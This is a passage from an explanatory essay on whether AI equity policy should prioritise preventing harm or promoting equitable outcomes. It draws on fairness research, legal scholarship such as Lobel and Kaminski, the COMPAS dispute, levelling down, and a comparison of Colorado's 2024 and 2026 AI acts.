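# Should AI policy for equity prevent harm or promote equitable outcomes?

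## What are the two approaches, and what is the dispute?

AI policy for equity is the set of laws, spending programmes and official guidance through which governments try to make artificial intelligence fair to disadvantaged groups. Such policy can aim to prevent harm or to promote equitable outcomes. To prevent harm, a hospital could test a medical chatbot that it has or is about to buy by asking the same question as a man and as a woman, or as a Black patient and as a white one, and checking whether either patient gets worse advice. To promote equitable outcomes, the hospital could commission a new chatbot for patients whose language no existing product serves.

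A hospital that ran the test would probably find something to fix. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from February 2025, covers 24 studies of large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Twenty-two of the studies reported bias by sex, race or another demographic trait. The true rate may be lower, since journals publish fewer studies that find nothing. The review also stops at July 2024, so the models in it are old.

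The commission would also meet a need. In *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) find that language models perform significantly better in health care in some languages than in others, and they attribute this to how much training and test data each language has. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (August 2026) reports that people who face barriers to health care are more likely than others to use generative AI for health information. If a hospital commissions nothing, its patients may therefore end up typing in a second language to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody on the staff has checked.

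### Definitions

Harm mitigation policies aim to prevent, detect or remedy damage AI does to disadvantaged groups. For example, a city might require employers to test their hiring software for differences in how it treats men and women. Equity promotion policies aim to get AI built and used in ways that leave disadvantaged groups better off. For example, a health ministry might pay for speech recognition in a minority language so that rural clinics can use it.

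Equity here means fairness that takes account of unequal starting points, whereas equality means identical treatment. A clinic treats its patients equally if it gives them all the same English leaflet, and equitably if it gives each of them a leaflet they can read. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covered 202 papers on equity from human-computer interaction and algorithmic fairness, and found that only 54 (27%) defined the word. Those papers used three kinds of definition. Some defined equity as distribution by need, as when a charity's algorithm sends donated food to the recipients who lack most. Some defined it as reward in proportion to contribution, and others as equal statistics across groups, which is closer to equality.

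Health research has the same gap. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (Efird, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 166 articles on AI and health equity and found that 22 gave a definition, most often one modelled on the World Health Organization's: the absence of unfair, avoidable or remediable differences among groups of people. This vagueness matters in practice because an official who promises "equitable AI" may mean equal error rates, which an auditor can check, or extra resources for people who start behind, which need funding.

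US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a lender's model lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without adequate justification. For example, a lender's model might lower scores for career breaks, and so reject more mothers, even though career breaks do not predict default. Harm mitigation aims to prevent both. Equity promotion can conflict with the rule against disparate treatment, because even a programme meant to help people treats them differently if it selects them by race or sex.

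The two approaches overlap more than these definitions suggest. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes "quality-of-service harms", meaning disparities in how useful a model is to people from different groups. By that description, the hospital's English chatbot already harms patients who speak other languages, and the new chatbot is a remedy. One can classify much of equity promotion as harm mitigation in this way. The approaches still differ in their starting point. Harm mitigation starts with an AI system and its effects on people, while equity promotion starts with a group of people and what they lack. An auditor who examines only existing tools will therefore not notice patients for whom nobody has built one.

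### The case for a change of emphasis

*Use large language models to promote equity* (Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) gives concrete form to the complaint that research and policy focus too much on harm, which the law professor Orly Lobel has also made. Its fifteen authors, mostly computer scientists and health researchers, posted a first version in December 2023, and the medical journal *NEJM AI* had published a revised one by January 2025. The paper starts from the idea that the choice of problem comes first. If developers choose uses that entrench the power of those who already have it, making the resulting tools slightly fairer does little for anyone else.

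The revised version proposes three uses, all in health care. One is detecting human bias in text. Doctors describe Black patients as "difficult" more often than white patients, and researchers studying such language have mostly had to search clinical notes for particular words. A language model can also identify tone and stereotypes, and can suggest neutral wording. Pierson and colleagues concede that language models have their own biases but argue that the models still catch far more than a keyword search. That only partly resolves the problem, because a model that has learned the doctor's stereotype may miss the sentences it should flag.

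Another proposed use is building datasets. Facts about a patient's housing, job or insurance are often in free-text notes, and researchers have to extract them by hand before they can measure a disparity. A language model can put them into a table. The remaining use, which covers the hospital's commission, is improving access to information through chatbots that answer questions in several languages for people who cannot easily see or afford a doctor, or that rewrite a diagnostic report in plain words. (The 2023 version also proposed helping people through matching systems, such as those for clinical trials, jobs and schools.) Only the access tools help patients directly, because bias detection and datasets show researchers and institutions a problem that someone must then act on.

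Pierson and colleagues argue that research has centred on risks and that policy has largely followed, with audits and regulation aimed at possible harms. They do not call for an end to audits, but their first recommendation is to add incentives for useful applications through research funding, targeted procurement (governments buying tools built for a stated need) and health insurance reimbursement. They argue that these incentives are needed because markets alone will not reward products for underserved groups.

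To support the claim about research, they counted papers. They started with 27,019 papers on language models, of which 2,016 contained a keyword related to equity. They sampled 100 of those 2,016, voted on whether each one really concerned equity, and by majority vote kept 33. Of the 33, 28 (85%) dealt with harms and 5 (15%) with opportunities.

That is a small sample. If it was random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of opportunity papers is about 7% to 31%, so the finding that most papers focus on harms would still hold, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The sample ends in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The keyword filter can also miss relevant papers, because engineers who build a translation system for a small language may never use the vocabulary of equity. Most importantly, the count covers papers rather than laws, so it doesn't show what governments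 have done. It also doesn't show what the right ratio would be.

Only about 7% of the language-model papers contained an equity keyword, so harm could easily dominate the equity literature even if the field as a whole is enthusiastic about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which values related to technical performance heavily outweighed all others, and infers that AI researchers may be predisposed to highlight the benefits of AI over its harms.

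### What other counts add

Other studies sort papers into different categories, so they do not update the 28 to 5 figure, but they do complicate it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Work on AI safety, which concerns misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, rose from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. The study defines AI ethics as research on harms and has no separate category for opportunities. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, so research on the dangers of AI does not necessarily address disadvantaged groups. Work on the harms that matter for equity may be losing ground to other worries about AI, a
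 trend that Pierson and colleagues do not suggest.

Kim and colleagues found a split closer to the reverse of the 28 to 5. Of their 202 papers, which run to September 2023, 55% developed an intervention to advance equity and 36% documented inequities, with some doing both. Much of the contrast comes from how the papers were coded. One intervention they count is an algorithm that removes racial cues from crime reports before prosecutors read them, which would ordinarily be called harm mitigation. The algorithm did not significantly change how often prosecutors brought charges. Kim and colleagues also note that few researchers checked whether their interventions improved equity.

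Anyone who counts only what computer scientists publish for one another will undercount helpful applications. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mapped research that applies language processing to the United Nations' development goals, which cover much more than equity. Most of this research appears outside the field's own conferences, by authors who don't regularly publish at them. Nearly half of the work in those outside venues concerns health.

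For the hospital's problem, though, Pierson and colleagues look right. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, reviewed 29 sources and found that the work on generative AI clustered around biased representation, such as how rarely image generators depict dark skin. The review found little research on what happens to patients when a language model handles communication in several languages. It is a small review, and one person did most of the selecting, but a hospital thinking of commissioning a chatbot would want the evidence that is missing.

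Publishing research on harm is not the same as mitigating it. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from ten years of leading venues and found that only 20 included recommendations for applying the findings in real systems. An advocate of harm mitigation could fairly answer Pierson and colleagues that the many papers on harm have not yet led to mitigation.

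Pierson and colleagues' claim about policy is too strong as a description of AI policy in general, although the evidence is mixed. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyses the AI provisions that the US Congress has enacted. More of them propose government support, convening or new institutions than tackle risks directly. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports from a global index that 52 countries (39%) have government-led initiatives in local-language technology and cultural inclusion. Some 47 have policy frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity, but few of those frameworks require developers to adapt their systems. In this area, governments seem more willing to run initiatives themselves than to impose requirements on developers. Support for AI in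 general is not the same as support for underserved groups, so Pierson and colleagues may still be right about the narrower body of law that deals with AI and disadvantage.

### Priority, money and the default

Hardly anyone defends one approach and rejects the other. Pierson and colleagues call harm mitigation necessary for many of the uses they propose; for example, a medical chatbot has to avoid unsound advice before it can help anybody. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, which Pierson wrote a year later with Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), aims to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its damage, and warns against both laissez-faire and overregulation. The health articles that Efird and colleagues reviewed recommend both institutional rules to prevent harm and training AI on doctors' past decisions to uncover hidden inequities in care.

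So the disagreement is over priority, money and what to do by default when the aims conflict. Priority matters because legislators and regulators have limited time and few people who understand the technology, and whichever aim they take up first tends to shape the institutions that follow. Money matters because a government can order companies to audit their products mostly at their own expense, whereas a tool for people the market doesn't serve usually needs public funding. The two aims can compete for staff even inside one hospital, where the same bilingual nurse could check the old chatbot's answers or help write the new one.

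The default is the hardest of these, as an invented example shows. Suppose the English chatbot answers 80 in 100 questions correctly. Patients who speak the unserved language now get correct answers to 30 in 100, mostly because nobody replies to the rest. The commissioned chatbot would answer 60 correctly. An auditor who compares the two chatbots finds a 20-point gap against a disadvantaged group, and a strict rule would require the hospital to keep the new one switched off. Someone who compares the new chatbot with the baseline, meaning the human or older process that an AI tool replaces, sees the gap between the groups shrink from 50 points to 20.

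The baseline comparison does not settle the matter, because 40 wrong answers are not the same as 40 unanswered questions. A patient who is confidently told the wrong dose may take it, whereas one who gets no answer may ring the ward. Whether the hospital should switch the chatbot on depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which it may not know until patients have used the chatbot. Someone who puts harm mitigation first will want the hospital to show that the chatbot is safe enough before switching it on. Someone who puts equity promotion first will object to keeping patients waiting in the meantime, and will want opponents to show that the chatbot does more harm than the wait.

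## What are the arguments for each priority?

People who put harm mitigation first usually think that it is worse to injure a patient than to leave one without help.

### The case for preventing harm first

In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that negative duties, such as the duty not to injure, are usually stricter than positive duties, such as the duty to give aid. For example, most people in rich countries let strangers abroad starve, which may be wrong, but sending them poisoned food would be worse. By this reasoning, a hospital that gives a patient incorrect dosage information through a chatbot does something worse than one that leaves the question unanswered.

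Not all philosophers accept the distinction. In 1975 James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the two men equally bad, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

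Even if Foot is right, the distinction between causing harm and failing to help is weaker for a hospital than for a stranger. A hospital has taken on a duty to care for its patients, so ignoring their questions is closer to neglect than to declining to give to charity. Schools and welfare offices have similar duties. A software company that has promised nothing to speakers of a small language is more like the stranger. Foot's argument therefore supports strict duties on companies more clearly than it supports inaction by public services. It also doesn't imply that a policy must be rejected whenever it harms someone. Health ministries vaccinate children although vaccines injure a few of them, because the benefits are much larger.

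Another argument for putting harm prevention first is that people often don't choose the AI systems used on them. A patient can refuse an operation, but a job applicant rarely chooses the software used to screen her. This is a good reason to tell people about a system and let them refuse it where possible. It is a weaker reason to withhold the system from everyone, because people who go without a useful tool usually didn't choose that either.

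It is also easier to hold someone responsible for harm than for missing help. If a lender's model wrongly rejects a customer, the customer can complain about the lender, but if nobody builds a model for a minority language, nobody in particular has failed. The difference is one of degree. The law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) points out in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI often causes harm across a whole society and that victims may struggle to prove the cause. And a legislature can make a ministry responsible for missing help by giving it the duty to provide that help.

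Finally, institutions can accept weak safeguards because a tool promises benefits. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) recounts how many US courts adopted software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly because reformers worried about biased judges. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined one such program, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants "high risk" 1.9 times as often as white defendants. So a tool adopted to make decisions fairer can have a large racial disparity that outsiders discover only later. The comparison does not show whether judges without the software were any fairer.

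### Do technical tools distract from structural causes?

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a "high risk" rating meant a similar probability of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have both ratings that mean the same thing for each group and equal error rates.

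Whether a tool passes an audit can depend on which measure the law specifies. Suppose that 45 in 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 24 in 100 in group B. A tool rates 50 people in group A high risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 16 reoffend. The high-risk rating is correct 80% of the time in both groups, so the tool could pass an audit that compares this figure. It could fail one that compares how often people who would not have reoffended are rated high risk. That happens to 10 of 55 such people in group A (18%) and 4 of 76 in group B (5%).

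Green thinks the solution is to look beyond the moment of decision. Even a perfectly accurate tool would send more Black defendants to jail before trial, because past and present discrimination has left Black communities in conditions that produce more crime. Governments could instead reduce the difference in risk through schooling, welfare and housing, or make a high risk rating less harmful to the person who gets it. Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. This criticism applies to audits, which take the decision as given, and equally to any programme that promotes equity by buying a tool without changing the conditions around it. Green still sees a role for some software, such as the tools several states use to clear old criminal records faster.

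Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, share the worry that a technical fix can become a cheap substitute for reform. A university might equalise its offers across groups while the high schools in poor neighbourhoods stay as bad as before. They nevertheless describe four modest ways in which computing can help:

- It can diagnose a problem, as when researchers showed that commercial facial analysis worked worst on women and people with darker skin.
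- It can force officials to define their aims. An agency that wants to protect households from sudden losses of income could minimise the number that fall into hardship, or minimise the risk to the worst-off household, and Abebe and colleagues report that these aims can rank households for subsidies in exactly opposite orders.
- It can show that a proposed technology won't work, as when experts told US immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would contribute to society.
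- It can draw attention to an old problem, because people who would not read a book about poverty may read one about the algorithms that administer welfare.

Neither paper measures whether tools displace reform. Abebe and colleagues mention one case that suggests otherwise. Los Angeles used a system that ranked homeless people for scarce housing, the mayor's 2016 homelessness strategy drew on it, and funding for housing and services then rose. The hospital should still watch for the risk, because a chatbot in a new language could make it easier to put off hiring interpreters.

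Abebe and colleagues also argue that the best alternative to a bad algorithm may be no algorithm. This argument is strong for police facial recognition, where greater accuracy can make surveillance more oppressive, but less persuasive for a medical chatbot, because patients mostly want it to work.

### Lobel's six fallacies

Orly Lobel's *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) makes the fullest case for putting the promotion of equitable outcomes first. Lobel accepts that the risks of AI are real but argues that legislators focus on them almost exclusively because of six "automation fallacies".

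The main mistake is a double standard. Critics demand perfection from a machine and forget to compare it with the people it would replace. A related mistake is to ignore scarcity. Journalists may report that software reads X-rays slightly worse than two trained radiologists working together, but most patients will never have two radiologists. People also give risks more weight than gains. Journalists ask whether a screening system is accurate enough, but rarely ask why a regulator has not yet approved one that would save lives.

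Another fallacy is to treat AI as fixed. Critics often retell the story of Amazon's recruitment software, which learned to prefer men, without adding that Amazon tested it, found the bias and never deployed it. Legislators also tend to consider only whether to adopt or ban a technology, when they could permit it and regulate its misuse. The last fallacy is to assume that AI's errors always do the most harm to the most vulnerable people. While researching an earlier book, *The Equality Machine* (2022), Lobel found that AI often, though not always, supports equality or could do so.

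Lobel's case study is a report that Congress requested from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, on how AI might help tackle online harms such as hate speech. The agency described many promising tools but advised Congress to avoid laws that would require or push companies to use them. It did not compare the tools with the human moderators who do the work now.

The arguments about perfection and scarcity are sound, and someone who puts preventing harm first can accept them. The argument against treating AI as fixed is weaker, because a better version next year does not help someone whom this year's version rejects. The claim about vulnerable people is empirical and needs more evidence than Lobel's article gives. Lobel surveys many beneficial uses but explicitly does not evaluate any of them.

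The argument about risks and gains is also a disagreement about values. Lobel treats the extra weight people give to risks as loss aversion, a known error of judgment. But Foot's followers give harm extra weight deliberately, because they think causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. Better statistics would not correct that view, because it rests on a moral judgment.

### Rights to automation and to complete data

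Many laws give people a right to a human decision-maker. By default, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by a machine. Lobel proposes a matching right to an automated decision where the machine is safer, fairer and more accurate. It would come with a duty to automate, and sometimes a ban on human intervention where it would bring back error and bias. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration could require hospitals to adopt an AI system once it proved safer for patients.

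Kaminski and two other law professors give this some support, warning that a system combining human and machine can have the worst faults of both. But a machine that is more accurate on average may be less accurate for a minority, and a ban on human intervention would then hurt the people equity policy is meant to help. To apply Lobel's right safely, a government would first have to test the machine's results for each group, as a bias audit does. Some people may also want a human to hear their case even if the human makes more mistakes. Kaminski argues that a chance to contest a decision gives people dignity and makes the system more legitimate, but how much accuracy to give up for that is a question of values.

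Lobel also proposes a right to complete and connected datasets. Privacy law generally favours "data minimization", which means organisations should collect no more data than they need. Lobel wants "data maximization" alongside it, because gaps in data can harm the people left out. Researchers long excluded women and minorities from clinical trials, so medical AI has less data about them. Boston used an app that detected potholes through drivers' phones, which risked sending repair crews to the neighbourhoods with the most smartphones. An employer that never records race or sex cannot easily find out whether its software discriminates.

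The privacy objection is that the same records can be used to hurt people. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many women feared that the authorities would use health and location data to identify those who sought one. Lobel acknowledges the fear but thinks privacy is too narrow a defence of women's rights, and wants regulation to focus more on the misuse of data than on its collection. But a later government could repeal the rules against misuse and exploit the records already collected, which it could not do if they had never been made.

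Calling this a right is also difficult because, while a patient can join a dataset without taking anything from anyone else, a complete dataset has to include people who would rather stay out. The hospital could avoid much of the problem by asking patients for their language, which it needs to treat them, and inviting volunteers to share more.

Contributors to a 2023 symposium on *The Equality Machine* raised broader objections, which Lobel describes in the closing essay, *Reply to the Dream Team*. Matthew Bodie thought the book dealt well with race and sex but neglected economic class. Lobel replied that the book sets out its social democratic values and deliberately leaves some choices to each society. That doesn't fully answer Bodie's objection, since a hiring tool can treat men and women alike and still favour applicants who could afford unpaid internships.

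Tomer Kenneth and Oren Tamir feared that robots for care work would make governments complacent, so that they would miss a chance to rethink care altogether. Lobel took the warning seriously but answered that inaction can be as dangerous as imperfect action, and that if critics refuse to take part, a few companies will shape the technology without them. Both sides are making predictions, and the answer may well depend on whether a country is expanding or cutting its care system.

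### Kaminski's objection to risk regulation

Lobel and Kaminski made nearly opposite criticisms in 2023 when writing about the draft EU AI Act. Lobel thought such laws discourage useful AI, while Kaminski thought they allow too much AI because they rely on risk regulation. This method tries to measure and reduce risks, then accepts those that remain in exchange for a social benefit. A government that chooses it has already decided that the technology should be used. For example, it will try to make facial recognition equally accurate for every race, but may never ask whether the police should be able to track everyone in a public square.

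Kaminski calls the method's known weaknesses its "policy baggage". Regulators who quantify risks tend to neglect those they cannot quantify, such as loss of dignity. They can also mistake ignorance for safety. In one case, regulators assumed that buried nuclear waste would never escape, and later learned that water could carry plutonium through fractures in the rock. A choice about values can also look like a technical one, as when engineers choose between the two measures of fairness in the COMPAS dispute.

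The usual tool is the impact assessment. Kaminski grants that a good one can reduce risk and make an organisation think, but a bad one is just a form the company fills in about itself. The draft EU AI Act generally required an independent body to approve systems that threatened physical safety, but it let developers certify their own work for most systems that threatened fundamental rights.

Kaminski sees the lack of a role for injured people as the biggest gap in risk regulation. Such regulation seldom compensates anyone, and outside safety cases, US law often gives victims of faulty systems few grounds to sue. Lawsuits also uncover information, because lawyers with a financial motive find documents that regulators never see. Kaminski would add liability, bans, licensing and monitoring after release.

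These proposals have drawbacks, which Kaminski discusses less. A small company building a tool for a poor community may be less able to survive a lawsuit than a large one. Still, the two critics' concerns are compatible, because a law can require a lot of paperwork, as Lobel fears, and prevent very little harm, as Kaminski fears. Both also want governments to be more active and recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer can try out a system under supervision.

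### Levelling down

Harm mitigation can also go wrong even when it meets its own targets. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how developers achieve equality by making some people worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it identifies 80 of every 100 white patients who will develop the disease, but only 60 of every 100 Black patients who will. The developers can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk and so find 70. This causes more false alarms, but an unnecessary scan is much better than a missed cancer. If the developers then want equal rates, the method that reduces overall accuracy least is to reclassify some uncertain white patients as low risk, until the software finds only 70 of them too. This closes the gap, but it leaves ten more white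 patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets. The software reduced gaps between groups both by improving results for the disadvantaged group and by worsening them for the advantaged group. They concede that these tests alone do not prove the worsening was unnecessary. But fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell whether any group's results got worse. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the detection rate for every group.

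Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. Developers set a minimum rate, such as finding at least 75 of every 100 cancers in each group, and improve the software's results for any group that falls short without worsening them for the others. This lowers overall accuracy, usually by causing more false alarms. The method suits cancer screening better than hiring. An employer with ten jobs can select more women only by selecting fewer men, so the women's gain depends on the men's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count that as the kind of levelling down they object to. A clinic with a fixed number of scans faces a similar limit.

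The philosophical question is whether equality matters in itself. A strict egalitarian thinks that a smaller gap is always an improvement in at least one respect, even if a city achieves it by abolishing public housing for everyone. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, whatever others have, and a sufficientarian wants everyone to reach a decent minimum. Few people are strict egalitarians, but a law that regulates only the gap fits that view, and the hospital could comply with it by making its English chatbot worse.

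Levelling down is probably the strongest argument against a common form of harm mitigation, though not against harm mitigation as such. An auditor who reports each group's results as well as the gap between them will notice it.

### Law and McCall on safety and equity

The sociologists Tina Law and Leslie McCall (2024) contrast safety and equity approaches to US AI policy and argue that the dominant safety approach is inadequate. According to a summary by the Stone Center (2024), the research centre where McCall works, they identify the safety approach with a voluntary risk-management framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. The main text for the equity approach is the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which recommends fair treatment that takes account of underserved communities.

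Law and McCall object to the safety approach largely because it leaves power with technology companies, which have an interest in defining risk narrowly. Law and McCall want more public participation, and more research on how companies influence policy and on how different groups understand inclusion in AI.

Law and McCall's equity approach is mostly harm mitigation in the sense used here, since it centres on protecting rights against unfair treatment. A government could adopt all of the *Blueprint* without commissioning any tools for underserved groups. Law and McCall also want AI to serve the public "in an expansive way", which is closer to Lobel's aim. But Lobel criticises the same *Blueprint* for concentrating on harms, so people who want policy to move towards equity can favour quite different laws.

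### The case for group-neutral policy

Some people reject both priorities. They think the government should make sure AI applies the same rules to everyone, and should not try to change how groups fare relative to one another. In the United States, people also defend this position on constitutional grounds. It starts from the idea that rights belong to individuals. If a city reserves a free tutoring program for a disadvantaged racial group, a wealthy child in the group can get a place while a poor child outside it cannot.

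Defenders of neutrality can add practical arguments. Officials who help people by race must decide who belongs to which race, and a later government can use the same power to favour other groups. Special treatment can also stigmatise the people it is meant to help, a danger that Green, who does not defend neutrality, takes from the legal scholar Martha Minow. A gap between groups doesn't prove that anyone has been unfair. Northpointe made this argument about COMPAS, attributing the unequal error rates to real differences in risk. Accurate, neutral software can also help a disadvantaged group. Green concedes that a perfect prediction tool might spare some low-risk Black defendants whom a judge would have stereotyped.

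Green's main reply is that a fair contest between people with unequal chances reproduces the inequality. A university that admits students strictly by grades will admit fewer from groups with worse schools. An advocate of neutrality can answer that the state should improve bad schools for every child in them, which is very close to what Green recommends.

Neutral policy allows much of what advocates of equity promotion want, provided that the government selects people by need. A hospital can commission a chatbot in a language that no existing product supports, for example, without asking patients their race. But selecting by need is not always enough. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, gave falsely high readings for many patients with darker skin during the Covid-19 pandemic, and some of them were treated late. A manufacturer cannot find such a fault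 without comparing results by skin colour. Advocates of neutrality who want the device to work equally well for every individual should accept that comparison. Those who object to any official use of racial categories will find it harder to accept, and rejecting it will leave some faults undiscovered.

### Values and facts

Suppose everyone at the hospital agreed on how many patients the new chatbot would help and how many it would injure. They could still disagree about how many patients it must help to justify one injury, whether it matters that English speakers get better answers, and whether a public body may choose a group to favour. These are disagreements about values, and a legislature has to settle them openly, because otherwise an auditor will settle them by default when choosing a formula.

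Better evidence would narrow other disputes. Researchers could track whether hospitals hire fewer interpreters after buying chatbots, which would test the fear of distraction. They could compare misuse of health records under strict and loose collection rules, which would test Lobel's confidence in regulating use. They could also check whether companies that fear lawsuits build safer tools or stop serving small groups of customers.

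## What do laws against algorithmic harm require?

Legislatures have several ways to stop AI from harming disadvantaged groups. The mildest laws require organisations to tell people about a system and explain its decisions. Stricter laws require them to reconsider a decision, assess the system's effects, take reasonable care, or answer in court for discriminatory results. The strictest laws ban certain uses of AI. Colorado is useful for comparing these approaches because its legislature passed a demanding AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a lighter one before that law took effect.

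### Colorado's two acts

Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*. The act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, disability, limited English or another protected trait. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

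The start date of Colorado's law moved from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement in April after the company xAI sued. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Both acts cover decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. They put duties on developers, who make a system, and on deployers, who use it. Only the state attorney general can enforce those duties. Suppose a warehouse company in Denver buys software that scores job applicants out of 100, then rejects a woman who scored 41. The company is the deployer, and the two acts treat it quite differently.

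| | SB 24-205 (2024, repealed) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Technology whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty to avoid discrimination | Reasonable care | None in the act itself, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
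| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | Not required |
| Notice before the decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the AI's role, with details of the system and data on request |
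| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Not required |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves and followed a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

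The 2024 act would have made the company look for discrimination in its software. The 2026 act only makes it answer to the people it turns down. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the replacement removes important testing requirements and exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems. (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.)

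Health care is one of those industries. Most hospitals and clinics are exempt except when they hire staff or decide who gets financial help with a bill, though they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. Colorado defined the problem as unfair decisions, which leaves out most unequal service. Even without the exemption, a chatbot that only answers questions would usually fall outside both acts because it doesn't decide anything about patients. So neither act would have made a hospital check whether its chatbot gives worse answers in some languages.

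### Notice and explanation

Under SB 26-189, the warehouse company must tell applicants about its use of the software before it makes a decision. A clear link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting the woman, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how she can correct her data, ask for a human review and find out more. If she asks, it must name the software and its developer, and list the types and sources of personal data used. The company may not know all this, so the developer must give it documents on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

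The statute left much of the detail to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required the company to give specific reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment", rather than just cite its "internal standards". The company would also have had to reveal the score of 41 and the data behind it. If the software had guessed the woman's social class from her address and past jobs, the company would have had to tell her that too. The 2024 act required disclosure of the main reasons for a decision, but SB 26-189 doesn't mention them, so the draft partly restored a requirement the legislature had dropped.

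Business groups thought the rules went too far. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce on a revised draft of 6 October, Crenshaw (2026) objected that companies would have to name every source of personal data, including data brokers, when the statute requires only "types, categories, and sources". This may be hard for a company whose software vendor buys data from another vendor. But an applicant told only that the data came from "public records" doesn't know where to get a mistake fixed.

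An explanation is useful for finding factual errors. If the software recorded a two-year gap in the woman's employment because she had changed her name, she can now find out and correct it. An explanation is much less useful for detecting discrimination, because she sees only her own result. To learn whether the software gives women lower scores than men, someone has to compare many applicants' scores, and SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to do that.

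The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains similar duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council backed postponing them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

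### When does the AI count?

All of Colorado's duties depend on whether the software "materially influenced" the decision. An employer might argue that its recruiter glanced at the score and then made up her own mind. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, noted in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that the August draft offered two competing tests, and that the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

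The technology industry wanted a high threshold. The trade association CCIA (2026) pointed to California, whose rules also start on 1 January 2027 and cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business falls outside those rules if a person who understands the output considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. California also exempts most small businesses, while Colorado's act has no minimum business size.

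The October draft was stricter than the industry wanted. According to Crenshaw, it presumed that the software had influenced a decision if the software's output was about the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a careful recruiter happens to agree with the software.

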